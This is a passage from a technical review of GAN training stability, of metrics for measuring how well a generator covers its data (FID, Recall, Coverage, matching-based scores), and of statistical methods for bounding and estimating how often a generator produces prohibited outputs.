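where s is the discriminator's raw score and each generated image G(z) is paired with a random real image x. The discriminator raises V and the generator lowers it. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so the generator has to match the score of real images rather than pass a fixed threshold.

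Sun and colleagues use an example with two data points and two generated points to explain why this helps. The table gives the value of each loss when the discriminator is optimal. The generator is trained to minimize this value.

| Position of the generated points | Original loss | Paired loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the same data point | −0.477 | −0.347 |
| One on a data point, one elsewhere | −0.347 | −0.347 |
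| One on each data point | −0.693 | −0.693 |

In the collapsed state, both generated points sit on the same data point. The optimal discriminator scores that location 1/3, because one of the three points there is real, and scores the missed data point 1. Averaging the four log terms of the original loss gives ¼[log(1/3) + log 1 + 2 log(2/3)], or −0.477. The collapsed state is a local minimum because a generated point has to leave the occupied data point to reach the missed one, which raises the loss to −0.347 before it can fall to −0.693.

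With the paired loss, one pair in the collapsed state consists of two identical points. Their scores always cancel, so this pair contributes log ½. The discriminator can separate the other pair's scores without limit, which makes that pair's contribution zero. These contributions stay the same as the misplaced point moves away, so it can reach the missed data point without raising the loss.

Sun and colleagues prove that, for n distinct data points, the original loss has nⁿ − n! bad local minima, or about 10 billion for ten points. The result also covers the hinge and least-squares losses. Under the paired loss, every arrangement has a path to the global minimum along which the loss never increases. But the loss can be flat along parts of the path, and Sun and colleagues note that a training algorithm may not be able to follow it. At the global minimum, the generated points are also exact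 copies of the training points.

The difference appeared in a test on two clusters centred at 0 and 4. With the original loss in its non-saturating form, the samples gathered near 0, the discriminator's scores at the two centres were close to 1/3 and 1, and its loss fell to about 0.48, as the calculation predicts. The paired loss escaped from the collapsed state about three times faster than the original. In further tests on clusters or digits of unequal frequency, the original loss led to mode collapse, while the paired loss came close to the true proportions. On CIFAR-10, the paired loss had a large advantage without spectral normalisation (33.8 against 49.1) but a small one with it (27.2 against 28.1).

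### Why R3GAN penalises both real and generated data

Pairing does not stop oscillation. In the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator always gives real data a score of 0, so the paired loss differs from the original only by a constant, and the parameters still circle. Huang and colleagues therefore added the gradient penalties and tested the combinations on StackedMNIST with a small network. The last column is the reverse KL divergence between the generated and true frequencies of the 1,000 modes.

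| Loss | Penalty on | Modes found | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | real and generated data | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Classic | real and generated data | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired | real data only | diverged | – |
| Classic | real data only | diverged | – |

With R₁ alone, the discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded, and changing γ between 0.1 and 100 did not stabilise the paired loss. Early in training, the generated images lie far from the real ones, so a powerful discriminator can be flat around every real image, as R₁ requires, and still be extremely steep around the generated ones. R₂ limits the slope there. StyleGAN2 trains successfully with only R₁, so whether both penalties are necessary depends on the rest of the design.

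The stable loss let Huang and colleagues remove most of StyleGAN2's special features and rebuild the networks with more recent components. On photographs of faces, StyleGAN2 had a Fréchet Inception distance of 7.52 after a short training run. Removing the features raised it to 12.46, the new loss lowered it only to 11.65, and the new architecture reduced it to 7.05. Most of the gain in image quality therefore came from the architecture. After full training, R3GAN had a distance of 2.75 and a recall of 0.49, compared with 3.78 and 0.43 for StyleGAN2.

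### What is proved and what later tests found

Huang and colleagues prove local convergence for the paired loss with either penalty. If training starts close enough to an equilibrium and the learning rate is small enough, the parameters approach the equilibrium at a steady rate. They assume that the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly. A continuous generator with Gaussian input cannot do this when gaps separate the modes, so the theorem does not strictly apply to such data. It also doesn't show that training from random weights gets close to an equilibrium.

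The full coverage of StackedMNIST is an experimental result, and the test is lenient because a mode counts as found if it appears once. With 26,000 samples, the number used in *PacGAN*, a mode produced at a tenth of its proper frequency would still have a 93% chance of appearing. The final R3GAN architecture again found all 1,000 modes and lowered the reverse KL to 0.029. With 26,000 samples, even a perfectly uniform generator would score about 0.02 because of sampling noise. But one rare mode affects this figure so little that it could be badly under-produced without anyone noticing.

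In *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, Lin, Huang and Liu (2026) tested R3GAN's loss on two-dimensional toy data. Their plots show that samples still concentrated in small parts of the data, because the generator mapped many latent inputs to nearly the same output. A generator can therefore reach every mode and still reproduce little of the variety within each.

They measured this problem in a classic GAN on a continuous ring. Adding R₁ raised recall from 0.75 to 0.95, but the share of real points with a generated point nearby rose only from 0.34 to 0.37. Their remedy trains an extra network to identify which latent input produced each sample, which is impossible if different inputs produce identical samples. Without R₁, this remedy raised the share to 0.85. On CIFAR-10, it raised the share from 0.64 to 0.73 without data augmentation, but only from 0.780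 to 0.784 with it. Within-mode collapse may therefore be a smaller problem in well-tuned image models than in the toy examples.

Relativistic losses have also varied in stability across experiments. *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity* (2025) found relativistic GANs generally harder to train than Wasserstein GANs on an older architecture, while *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) adopted R3GAN, a relativistic GAN, for embryo images because of its stability. Other recent systems have kept older losses. ROAD uses the non-saturating loss, and *Genome-to-Image Translation* uses WGAN-GP.

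### Choices and warning signs

For a new generator, these results suggest the following order of work:

1. Build a small test set with modes that a program can count. Include at least one mode as rare as the rarest case that matters in the application.
2. Start with the paired loss and penalties on both real and generated data. Leave out batch normalisation, because the penalties assume that each score depends on one image only. Huang and colleagues also used a low learning rate and no momentum, and report that departing from these choices often made training fail.
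3. Once training is stable, lower γ gradually and watch both image quality and the mode count. Too strong a penalty slows learning and can reduce quality.
4. If modes are still missing, try a larger discriminator or pack two samples together. *PacGAN* tested packing with the classic and Wasserstein losses, so its benefit with the paired loss is uncertain.
5. Keep a running average of the generator's weights, which reduces the effect of oscillation. In the Dirac-GAN, the average over a full circle is the correct answer.
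6. Save versions throughout training and repeat the run with several random seeds. Choose the version to release by its mode count and violation rate, since the last one may have collapsed.

| Sign | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator loss and generator gradient both near zero, samples not improving | Vanishing gradients | Strengthen the penalties or train the discriminator less often |
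| Losses rise and fall regularly, and saved versions produce different modes | Oscillation or cycling | Strengthen the zero-centred penalties |
| Discriminator loss settles well below 0.693 and the samples look alike | Training stuck in a collapsed state | Switch to the paired loss or add packing |
| Discriminator's gradient grows rapidly on generated images | Divergence | Add the penalty on generated data |
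| A generator layer's largest singular value keeps growing, or the discriminator's loss jumps after a long decline | Late collapse | Return to an earlier version |
| Discriminator recognises training images but not other real images | Memorisation by the discriminator | Add data or augmentation, and check the generator for copies |

An automatic diversity score is not a safe substitute for counting modes. In tests on medical scans, *M3-Score* (2026) removed up to 80% of a generated set to imitate mode dropping. Recall should fall when modes are dropped, but a common form based on nearest neighbours rose at all twelve layers tested in the network used to compare the images. At one layer it rose from 0.086 to 0.308.

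## Measuring how much of the data a generator covers

Unlike StackedMNIST, most collections of photographs have no list of modes to count, so developers estimate coverage by comparing real images with generated ones. They choose a measure of similarity, draw a set of each, compute one or more scores, and then look for the real cases the generator missed.

### Choosing features and drawing samples

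Pixel values are a poor basis for similarity, because a photograph shifted by one pixel looks the same but can differ from the original at almost every point. Evaluators therefore pass each image through a neural network trained for another task and compare the numbers it produces, called features. Older scores use networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Newer work often uses DINOv2, which was trained on unlabeled images.

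A score can detect only the differences that its features capture, and features from a network trained on photographs can be misleading for data that look nothing like photographs. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) scored handwritten digits from a GAN that looked good. With features from a network trained on ImageNet photographs, the digits scored 0.047 for realism, on a scale where a perfect generator averages 1. With fewer features from an untrained network of the same type, they scored 0.491. For spoken digits converted into images of their sound frequencies, a score for variety rose from 0.029 with the ImageNet features to 0.572 with the untrained ones. The higher score better matched the range of digits in the samples.

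A useful baseline is to split the real images into two sets and score one against the other, which shows what a perfect generator would achieve. The two sets should be the same size, because many scores change with the number of samples. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) compared two random sets of 10,000 bedroom photographs this way to measure how large a difference chance alone produces.

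### The Fréchet Inception Distance

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) has long been the most popular score for image generators. It takes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features in each set, treats both sets as Gaussian, and computes

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2)),

where r marks the real set, g marks the generated set, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this is (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation.

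Suppose the real feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Three different generators would each have an FID of 0.25: one with the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, which has lost variety; one with the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.5, which produces too many extreme outputs; and one with the right standard deviation whose outputs are all shifted by 0.5. A developer cannot tell from the FID alone which of these problems a generator has.

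FID can also miss a fault altogether. If the real feature is −1 half the time and 1 the other half, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. A generator that draws from a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation has an FID of zero, although about 90% of its outputs are more than 0.1 from both real values.

### Precision, Recall, Density and Coverage

To separate quality from variety, evaluators use pairs of scores based on nearest neighbours. Let x₁, …, x_N be the features of the real images and y₁, …, y_M those of the generated images. Around each point, draw a ball whose radius is the distance to the point's k-th nearest neighbour in its own set. Write B(x) for the ball around a real point and B(y) for the ball around a generated one. The four common scores, capitalised here to distinguish them from the general ideas, are:

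- Precision = (1/M) × the number of generated points that lie in at least one B(x)
- Recall = (1/N) × the number of real points that lie in at least one B(y)
- Density = (1/(kM)) × the sum, over all generated points, of the number of balls B(x) that contain the point
- Coverage = (1/N) × the number of balls B(x) that contain at least one generated point

Precision and Density measure the quality of generated samples, while Recall and Coverage measure their variety. Recall uses balls around generated points and Coverage uses balls around real ones, so the two can give very different results.

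In a small example, the real data are six points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, which form two equal modes. With k = 2, the middle point of each mode has a ball of radius 1, and the other points have balls of radius 2. Generator A produces 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 7, so it misses the second mode and puts one sample in the gap. Generator B produces the same samples except for 11.1 instead of 7, so it reaches the second mode but only a third as often as it should.

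| Score | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Density | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Coverage | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Generator A's Recall is much too high because of the stray sample at 7. That sample is 5.8 away from its second-nearest generated neighbour, so its ball extends from 1.2 to 12.8 and contains the whole second mode. Coverage avoids this error because no ball around a real sample contains 7.

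Coverage fails for generator B because the single sample at 11.1 lies inside all three balls of the second mode, so the whole mode counts as covered. In a large sample, a few generated images in a crowded region can likewise make many real images count as covered.

Naeem and colleagues found that unusual outputs can inflate Recall. When they added the most unusual outputs of a trained StyleGAN to its other samples, Recall rose by more than 11% on faces and 15% on bedrooms, while Coverage rose by less than 2%. They also started with a perfect generator for ten modes and shifted more and more of its samples into one of them. Recall did not fall until that mode held 90% of the samples, while Coverage fell gradually.

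Coverage also has a known value for a perfect generator. If the real and generated sets are large, equal in size and drawn from the same distribution, each neighbour of a real point is equally likely to be real or generated. The point counts as uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours are all real, so the expected Coverage is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or 0.969 for k = 5. Recall has no such formula. Naeem and colleagues measured a Recall of 0.67 for two samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, from which a reader could wrongly conclude that a perfect generator misses a third of the data.

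### Counting and matching the samples

Coverage counts a ball as covered whether it contains one generated point or a hundred. In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) count the generated points instead. Each real point's score is the number of generated points in its ball divided by k, capped at 1, and the raw score is the average over all real points. For generator B, the first mode scores 1 and the second scores 0.5, so the raw score is 0.75.

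The raw score needs calibration because even a perfect generator averages only about 0.75 with k = 5 and large samples. Salvy and colleagues calculate the expected raw score for an otherwise perfect set containing a given share of useless samples, then use this to convert raw scores into shares of good samples. As they replaced more CIFAR-10 images with noise, the calibrated score, Clipped Coverage, fell linearly, unlike any other variety score they tested.

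Their Clipped Density corrects Density in a similar way. It limits each generated sample's contribution to 1, limits each ball's radius to the median radius, and divides the result by the real data's own score. One normalising flow trained on CIFAR-10 scored 2.47 on Density, where a perfect generator would score about 1, but 0.00 on Clipped Density. More than 48,000 of the 50,000 balls around real images contained no generated images, while four balls around unusual photographs, such as one of a camouflaged cat, contained over 10,000 each.

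Salvy and colleagues propose interpreting these scores without a comparison model. A GAN trained on about 110,000 chest X-rays had a Clipped Density of 0.06 and a Clipped Coverage of 0.03. These match the scores of sets in which 6% and 3% of the images, respectively, are good and the rest are noise. The coverage score does not mean that the GAN misses 97% of the kinds of X-ray in the data. Both low scores may partly reflect the DINOv2 features, which were not designed for medical scans.

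Clipped Coverage can still count one generated sample many times, since the sample may lie in many balls. *CADMA* (2026) allows each sample to count only once:

1. Draw the balls around the real points, but limit every radius to the average radius so that isolated points do not get huge balls.
2. Link each real point to every generated point in its ball.
3. Choose as many links as possible so that no real or generated point belongs to more than one. A standard algorithm finds this largest matching exactly.

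With N points in each set, let m be the number of matched pairs, c the number of real points with at least one link, and g the number of generated points with at least one link. The method reports three scores:

matched coverage = m/N, dropping = (c − m)/N, collapse = (g − m)/N

For generator B, the first mode has three real points and five generated ones, which gives three pairs, and the second mode gives one pair. Matched coverage is therefore 4/6, or 0.67, which equals the overlap between the true mode proportions and the generator's. Two real points in the second mode and two generated points in the first are unpaired, so dropping and collapse are both 0.33.

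The names "dropping" and "collapse" can mislead. Generator A misses the second mode entirely, which most papers would call mode dropping, but its dropping score is zero, with matched coverage of 0.5 and collapse of 0.33. *CADMA* counts a real point as dropped only if it has some generated neighbours but too few, so a completely missing mode lowers matched coverage instead. The collapse score measures any local surplus of samples, even in a generator that reaches every mode. A low dropping score is a good sign only if matched coverage is high.

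The main controlled test in *CADMA* uses a mixture of seven Gaussian modes. It starts with a perfect set of samples and gradually moves samples from six of the modes into the seventh, so the true coverage falls from 1 to 1/7. Matched coverage stayed close to the true value throughout, while most other scores stayed too high. The dropping score rose as the six modes lost samples, then fell when they disappeared. Other tests repeated the procedure with CIFAR-10 classes or replaced the removed samples with outliers. The table gives the average absolute error against the true value.

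| Score | Seven modes, samples moved to one | Gaussian modes, outliers added | CIFAR-10, samples moved to one class | CIFAR-10, outliers added | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.252 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| Coverage | 0.204 | 0.203 | 0.239 | 0.189 | 0.209 |
| Clipped Coverage | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| Matched coverage | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.027 |

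Most of the improvement comes from counting samples, which Clipped Coverage already does. Matching adds a smaller gain and the two diagnostic scores, and takes about 1% more computing time. It also needs larger neighbourhoods (these tests used k = 70), because matched coverage falls below 1 even for well-matched sets if k is small.

### Sanity checks

Before these newer scores appeared, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of scores for quality and variety on artificial distributions where the right behaviour is known. Fourteen of the checks tested whether a score measures what it should. Recall and Coverage each passed five. The best variety score, probabilistic Recall, passed seven. It uses a probability instead of a yes-or-no test of whether a point lies in a ball. Salvy and colleagues ran the same checks on Clipped Coverage, which also passed seven.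 They argue that an eighth result should count as a pass, because a coverage score ought to fall when invented modes take samples away from real ones.

Every score failed to detect a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical, because the distances in the other dimensions outweigh it. This is a serious weakness if one small detail separates a rare case from a common one. All the scores also changed with the number of real examples, and many still did at around 10,000.

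Räisä and colleagues conclude that the scores they tested can at best rank generators and cannot show whether one is good enough. They accept that an imperfect score can be useful, but argue that users must know which of its failures apply to their data. The scores they recommend for detecting mode dropping include probabilistic Recall, but its average error in *CADMA*'s tests was 0.174, five times that of Clipped Coverage. Developers should therefore test a score on their own data by removing known cases from a set of real images and checking that the score falls by the right amount.

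### Finding out what is missing

A score of 0.8 doesn't identify the cases that make up the other 0.2. One way to find them is the matching method, which sorts individual images into covered and uncovered ones. *CADMA* shows that old-style aircraft and roosters were among the uncovered images for a StyleGAN-XL model trained on CIFAR-10. The generator could make ostrich-like birds but made too few, and it made too many red cars.

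If the important cases belong to known categories, a classifier can count them in both the real data and the generated samples. A mode that makes up 0.1% of the data should appear about ten times in 10,000 samples if the generator produces it at the same rate, and the chance that it never appears is only about 1 in 22,000. A count of zero is therefore strong evidence that the generator produces too little of the mode, but a count of five is weak evidence, because chance alone would give five or fewer about 7% of the time.

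Classifier errors can hide a missing mode. In a sample of 10,000 generated images, a classifier that wrongly gives a mode's label to 1% of other images will label about 100 images when the mode is absent. If the mode makes up its proper 0.1% of the sample and the classifier recognises 95% of those images, it will label about 109. The difference is about the size of the random variation in such counts, so a person has to check the labelled images.

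Bau and colleagues measured how well generators cover the objects within scenes. They ran a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes, on 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images, and compared the average area of each class. A Progressive GAN trained on churches produced too few people, cars and fences. A StyleGAN trained on bedrooms matched the areas of beds and curtains but produced too few doors, wardrobes and people. They also applied the FID formula to these areas instead of the usual features, and found a distance of 428.4 for a Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty, 85.2 for the Progressive GAN and 22.6 for the StyleGAN.

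They then looked for individual failures. For a real photograph that contained an under-produced object, they estimated the latent input most likely to reproduce it. Starting from that estimate, they searched for values at an intermediate layer that would make the remaining layers redraw the photograph as closely as possible. Every image the generator makes passes through that layer, so if the remaining layers cannot draw an object, the whole generator cannot draw it either. The search can fail even when a solution exists, but the method reproduced the generator's own images almost perfectly.

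The reconstructions omitted large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence entirely, rather than showing them blurred or distorted. The method is limited to objects that the segmentation network can recognise.

A third approach trains a classifier on generated images alone and tests it on real ones. If the generator misses part of a class, the classifier never learns to recognise that part. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) replaced every ImageNet training image with a generated image of the same class. A classifier trained on the real images correctly classified 73.1% of real test images, compared with 42.7% for one trained on images from BigGAN-deep. Comparing the two classifiers' accuracy on each class shows which classes the generator fails to capture.

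BigGAN-deep had a much better FID than VQ-VAE-2, a variational autoencoder (11.8 against 38.1), but a classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2's images was more accurate than one trained on BigGAN-deep's, at 54.8%.

Low accuracy indicates a problem with the generator, but a flawed generator can still score high. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a generator could mix real-looking images with pure noise and still train a good classifier, because the noise does not resemble any test image. A generator that had memorised its training set would get the same accuracy as the real data. The classifier needs only enough variety to tell the classes apart, so it may do well even if the generator leaves out rare members of a class.

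### The birthday test

*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) estimates how many distinct images a GAN can produce from how often duplicates appear in its samples. The method uses the same effect that makes two people in a group of 23 slightly more likely than not to share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. Arora and Zhang drew a batch of s samples, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked by eye whether any pair showed essentially the same image. They repeated this with different batch sizes to find how large s must be for even odds of a duplicate.

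If a generator has n equally likely outputs, the chance that s samples contain no duplicate is about exp(−s²/(2n)). Setting this to ½ gives

n = s²/(2 log 2) ≈ 0.72 s².

Batches of about 400 images from DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN trained on about 200,000 photographs of faces, had an even chance of containing a duplicate. This suggests that DCGAN could produce around 115,000 distinct faces, fewer than in its training set. Another GAN, which also learned to map images back to latent inputs, reached even odds with batches of 1,000, which suggests about 720,000 distinct faces. A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 with class labels reached even odds with 500 samples for aeroplanes but only 50 for cars. The result for cars suggests about 1,800 distinct images, although the dataset has 6,000 pictures of cars.

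The duplicates did not match any training image, so the generators had not simply memorised the data. With DCGAN, the estimated number of faces grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off. This agrees with the theorem that a discriminator of limited size cannot distinguish the data from a limited set of images.

The estimate fails when some outputs are much more likely than others. Suppose a generator returns one image 10% of the time and otherwise draws from billions of equally likely images. A batch of 17 samples has about even odds of containing that image at least twice, and the formula would then give about 200 distinct outputs. Arora and Zhang note that such an imbalance is itself a fault in the generator, but it is a different fault from having few outputs. The test also works poorly on blurry images, which are hard to tell apart, and on images with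 recurring noise patterns.

Passing the test says nothing about which outputs are missing. A generator could produce billions of different faces and never a child's.

### Rare modes and copies

All the comparisons depend on which real images are in the evaluation sample. A mode that makes up 1 in 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000, and one that makes up 1 in 100,000 has a 90% chance. If a mode is absent from the sample, a generator that omits it does not worsen its score on any metric that compares real and generated images. Drawing more generated images does not help, because the mode is still missing from the real sample.

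Coverage can fail to detect that a generator misses a rare mode, even when the real sample contains a few examples of it. Suppose the generator reproduces everything else perfectly and the sample contains one example of the missing mode. Its five nearest real neighbours all lie in other modes, so with k = 5 its ball extends into them. There is a 97% chance that a generated image from another mode falls inside the ball and the example counts as covered, by the same reasoning that gave 0.969 for a perfect generator. With five examples, the chance for each is still 50%. A ball can stay within the rare mode only if the sample contains at least six examples of it. The limit on the radius in *CADMA* prevents this error if the rare mode lies farther from the rest than the average radius.

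Even when a missing mode lowers a coverage score, the drop may be too small to distinguish from variation between image sets. Losing a mode that makes up 0.5% of the data would lower Clipped Coverage by about 0.005, but the score's standard deviation was as high as 0.008 when Salvy and colleagues repeated a test with ten different sets of 50,000 ImageNet images.

Averages are the wrong tool for a requirement that covers every case. Zhong, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage*, propose a stricter definition of complete coverage:

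q(x) ≥ ψ · p(x) for every output x,

where ψ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With ψ = 0.5, the generator must produce every mode, however rare, at least half as often as it occurs in the data. No finite sample can confirm this for modes that the sample does not contain.

Almost all of these measures also fail to detect copying. A generator that returned random training images would score as well as fresh real data, because the training images are themselves samples from the data distribution. The birthday test would give only an estimate of the training set's size. Finding copies requires searching directly for generated images that are unusually close to individual training images.

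If developers already know about a rare case, they can collect real examples of it and score the generator on those alone. A few hundred images of a rare medical condition, for example, are enough to measure coverage within it, whereas a general sample might include only one.

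## Measuring how often a generator produces prohibited outputs

Developers can estimate the violation rate q(B) of any generator from its samples and a validity oracle, without comparing the samples with real data. But acceptable rates are usually so low that a test of ordinary size may contain no violations.

### A basic test

1. Write a rule for B that gives the same answer whoever applies it. For molecules or tables, a program can do this, for example by checking that no patient's discharge date comes before the admission date. If people judge the outputs, have two of them label the same sample and compare their answers.
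2. Choose the number of samples, n, in advance. Generate them with the same saved version and settings that users will have, and draw a fresh latent input for each one.
3. Apply the oracle to every sample and count the violations, k.
4. Report k and n with an upper bound on the rate.

The upper bound matters most when k is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance that n independent samples contain no violation is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

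(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ log(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If 10,000 samples contain no violations, the violation rate could still be 0.03%, or 3,000 violations in ten million outputs. More generally, Hanneke and colleagues state that checking for a rate of ε with confidence 1 − δ takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε oracle queries. They add that no test can establish with certainty that the rate is zero.

If the sample contains k violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is the rate at which a sample of that size would contain k or fewer violations only 5% of the time. This is called the Clopper-Pearson bound.

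| Violations in 10,000 samples | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Violations in ten million outputs at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.030% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.047% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.063% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.105% | 10,500 |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.170% | 17,000 |

These bounds are one-sided. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side and gives an upper bound of about 3.7/n for a clean sample. The textbook formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unsafe here because its interval for a clean sample runs from zero to zero. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies learned by trial and error, rejects such approximations for this reason and uses the exact interval. It also notes that the exact guarantee requires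 independent trials from one fixed distribution. The guarantee would therefore not hold for ten thousand images made by slightly varying 100 latent inputs.

A low overall rate of prohibited outputs can hide a high rate in one class. If a test draws ten samples from each of a generator's 1,000 classes and finds no prohibited outputs, the upper bound on the rate is 0.03% overall but 26% within any one class.

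Choosing the saved version with the fewest violations also makes the bound less reliable. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions that all have a true rate of 0.04%. Each has a 1.8% chance of showing no violations in 10,000 samples, but there is a 31% chance that at least one of the 20 will show none. The developer would then report an upper bound of 0.03%, which is below the true rate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the permitted error probability by the number of candidates. For 20 versions, this raises the bound for a sample with no violations from 3/n to 6/n. The developer can instead pick a version first and test it on fresh samples, which keeps the bound at 3/n.

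### Errors in the detector

The calculations so far assume an oracle that makes no mistakes, but an automatic detector's errors distort counts of violations just as they distort counts of rare modes. If 0.01% of outputs are violations, 10,000 samples contain about one, and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of valid outputs adds about 100 false alarms.

If the detector's error rates are known, a correction is possible in principle. Let s be the share of violations that the detector catches and f the share of valid outputs that it wrongly flags. The expected share of flagged outputs is

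a = s·r + f·(1 − r), which gives r = (a − f)/(s − f).

In the example, with s = 95%, the expected value of a is 1.0094%, and the formula returns the correct rate of 0.01%. But with a sample of 10,000, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.1%, ten times the rate. Reducing the standard error to half the rate would take about 4.5 million samples. The developer would also need to know f very precisely. If f were actually 1.05% instead of the assumed 1%, the estimate would be too high by about 0.05%, five times the true rate.

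Having a person check the flagged outputs is usually better. In the example, this means checking about 101 outputs, and it removes the false alarms. It still does not count the violations that the detector missed, so the bound for a clean result becomes 3/(s·n), or 3.75/n with s = 80%.

Estimating s requires known violations, and the detector may miss more of the violations this generator produces than of those used for the estimate. Checking some of the unflagged outputs by hand is likely to reveal misses only if they are frequent. If a person checks 3,000 unflagged outputs and finds no violations, violations could still make up 0.1% of all unflagged outputs.

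### Searching the latent space

Random sampling becomes impractical when prohibited outputs are very rare. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a developer needs three million samples with no prohibited outputs. A search can find violations much faster. It starts from a random latent input, computes how small changes to that input would affect the detector's score (the gradient), and adjusts the input step by step towards outputs that the detector flags as prohibited. This is straightforward for a GAN because the gradient passes through the generator only once.

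*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) looked for latent inputs that led to distorted images or images without the requested object. Gradients tend to vanish over the many steps of a diffusion model, so the search used a shortcut from the latent input to a later step. The paper also tested StyleGAN-XL, a GAN.

A search also finds the classifier's mistakes, because it moves towards any output that scores highly. With an ordinary gradient search on the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 2.1, the classifier labelled 64.3% of searches successful, but human reviewers confirmed only 12.5%. Liu and colleagues' own method used several classifiers together, including one trained on outlines. Its success rate was 100% as measured by the classifiers and 80.7% as judged by human reviewers. For StyleGAN-XL, the figures were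 100% and 85.0%.

A confirmed result proves that the generator can produce the output, but does not show how often it will. Around some of the failures, Liu and colleagues found connected regions of latent space where every sample gave a similar distorted image. They concluded that random sampling would produce such images with "meaningful probability". They did see distorted images in random samples too, but the existence of a region does not establish its probability. Consider two regions in a 64-dimensional Gaussian latent space:

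- The region where the first coordinate is above 3 has a probability of 0.13%.
- A box that allows each coordinate to vary by only 0.1 in either direction has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁷⁰.

A search could find a prohibited output whether the generator produces them often or rarely. Liu and colleagues checked that the latent input looked like an ordinary random draw, but this does not distinguish the two cases, because an ordinary-looking input can lie in a tiny region of latent space that produces prohibited outputs.

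In their own measurements, region size and frequency are only loosely related. For object categories that the models handled badly, they compared the size of the failure regions with the share of random samples that did not show the object. The failure regions were 2.5 times as large in GLIDE, an older model, as in Stable Diffusion 2.1 (0.060 versus 0.024), but the failure rate was about 19 times as high (50.5% versus 2.7%).

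A search that finds no prohibited outputs does not prove that the generator cannot produce them, since the search may have started in the wrong place or relied on a poor detector.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling turns the results of a search into a frequency. The developer draws latent inputs from a distribution h that produces violations often, then gives each violation a weight that corrects for this. If π is the original latent distribution, then

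q(B) = E[1(G(z) ∈ B) · π(z)/h(z)], with z drawn from h,

where 1(·) is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The method works for GANs because the weight depends only on the density of the latent input, which is known, and not on q(x), which is not.

Suppose a generator takes standard Gaussian latents and produces a prohibited image whenever the first coordinate, z₁, exceeds 4, which happens about once in 32,000 samples. Ten thousand ordinary samples would probably contain no violations. If the latents are instead drawn from h, the same Gaussian with its centre moved to 4 in that coordinate, about half the samples are violations. Each violation is weighted by exp(8 − 4z₁) to correct for the shift. Ten thousand samples from h then estimate the violation rate with a standard error of about 2% of its value. Ordinary sampling would need about 70 million samples for the same precision.

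The estimate can be too low if the search missed a second group of violations. Suppose the generator also produces prohibited images when the first coordinate is below −4. This doubles the true rate, but h almost never produces such inputs, so the estimate would be half the true rate. Repeated runs would still agree to within about 2%.

*Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues, 2025) shows that repeated runs can give nearly the same wrong estimate. The paper uses the latent space of a normalising flow to estimate how often three simulated vehicles would fail. The true rates were between 0.4% and 0.7%. The average estimate was 4% too low for a racecar, 48% too high for a wheeled robot and 61.5% too low for an F-16 fighter jet. Over 20 runs, the F-16 estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.1% of the true rate. Developers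 should therefore first test such a method on a more common violation, whose rate they can check by ordinary sampling.

### Approaching the rare event in stages

Adaptive multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into several more common ones. It needs a score that rises as an output gets closer to B, such as a detector's raw score. For a GAN, it could work as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 latent inputs and score the resulting outputs.
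2. Set a threshold that only the top tenth exceed, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again. Move each copy by small random steps that preserve the Gaussian distribution, and reject any step that takes the score below the threshold.
4. Repeat with a higher threshold until it reaches B, then multiply the shares that survived each stage.

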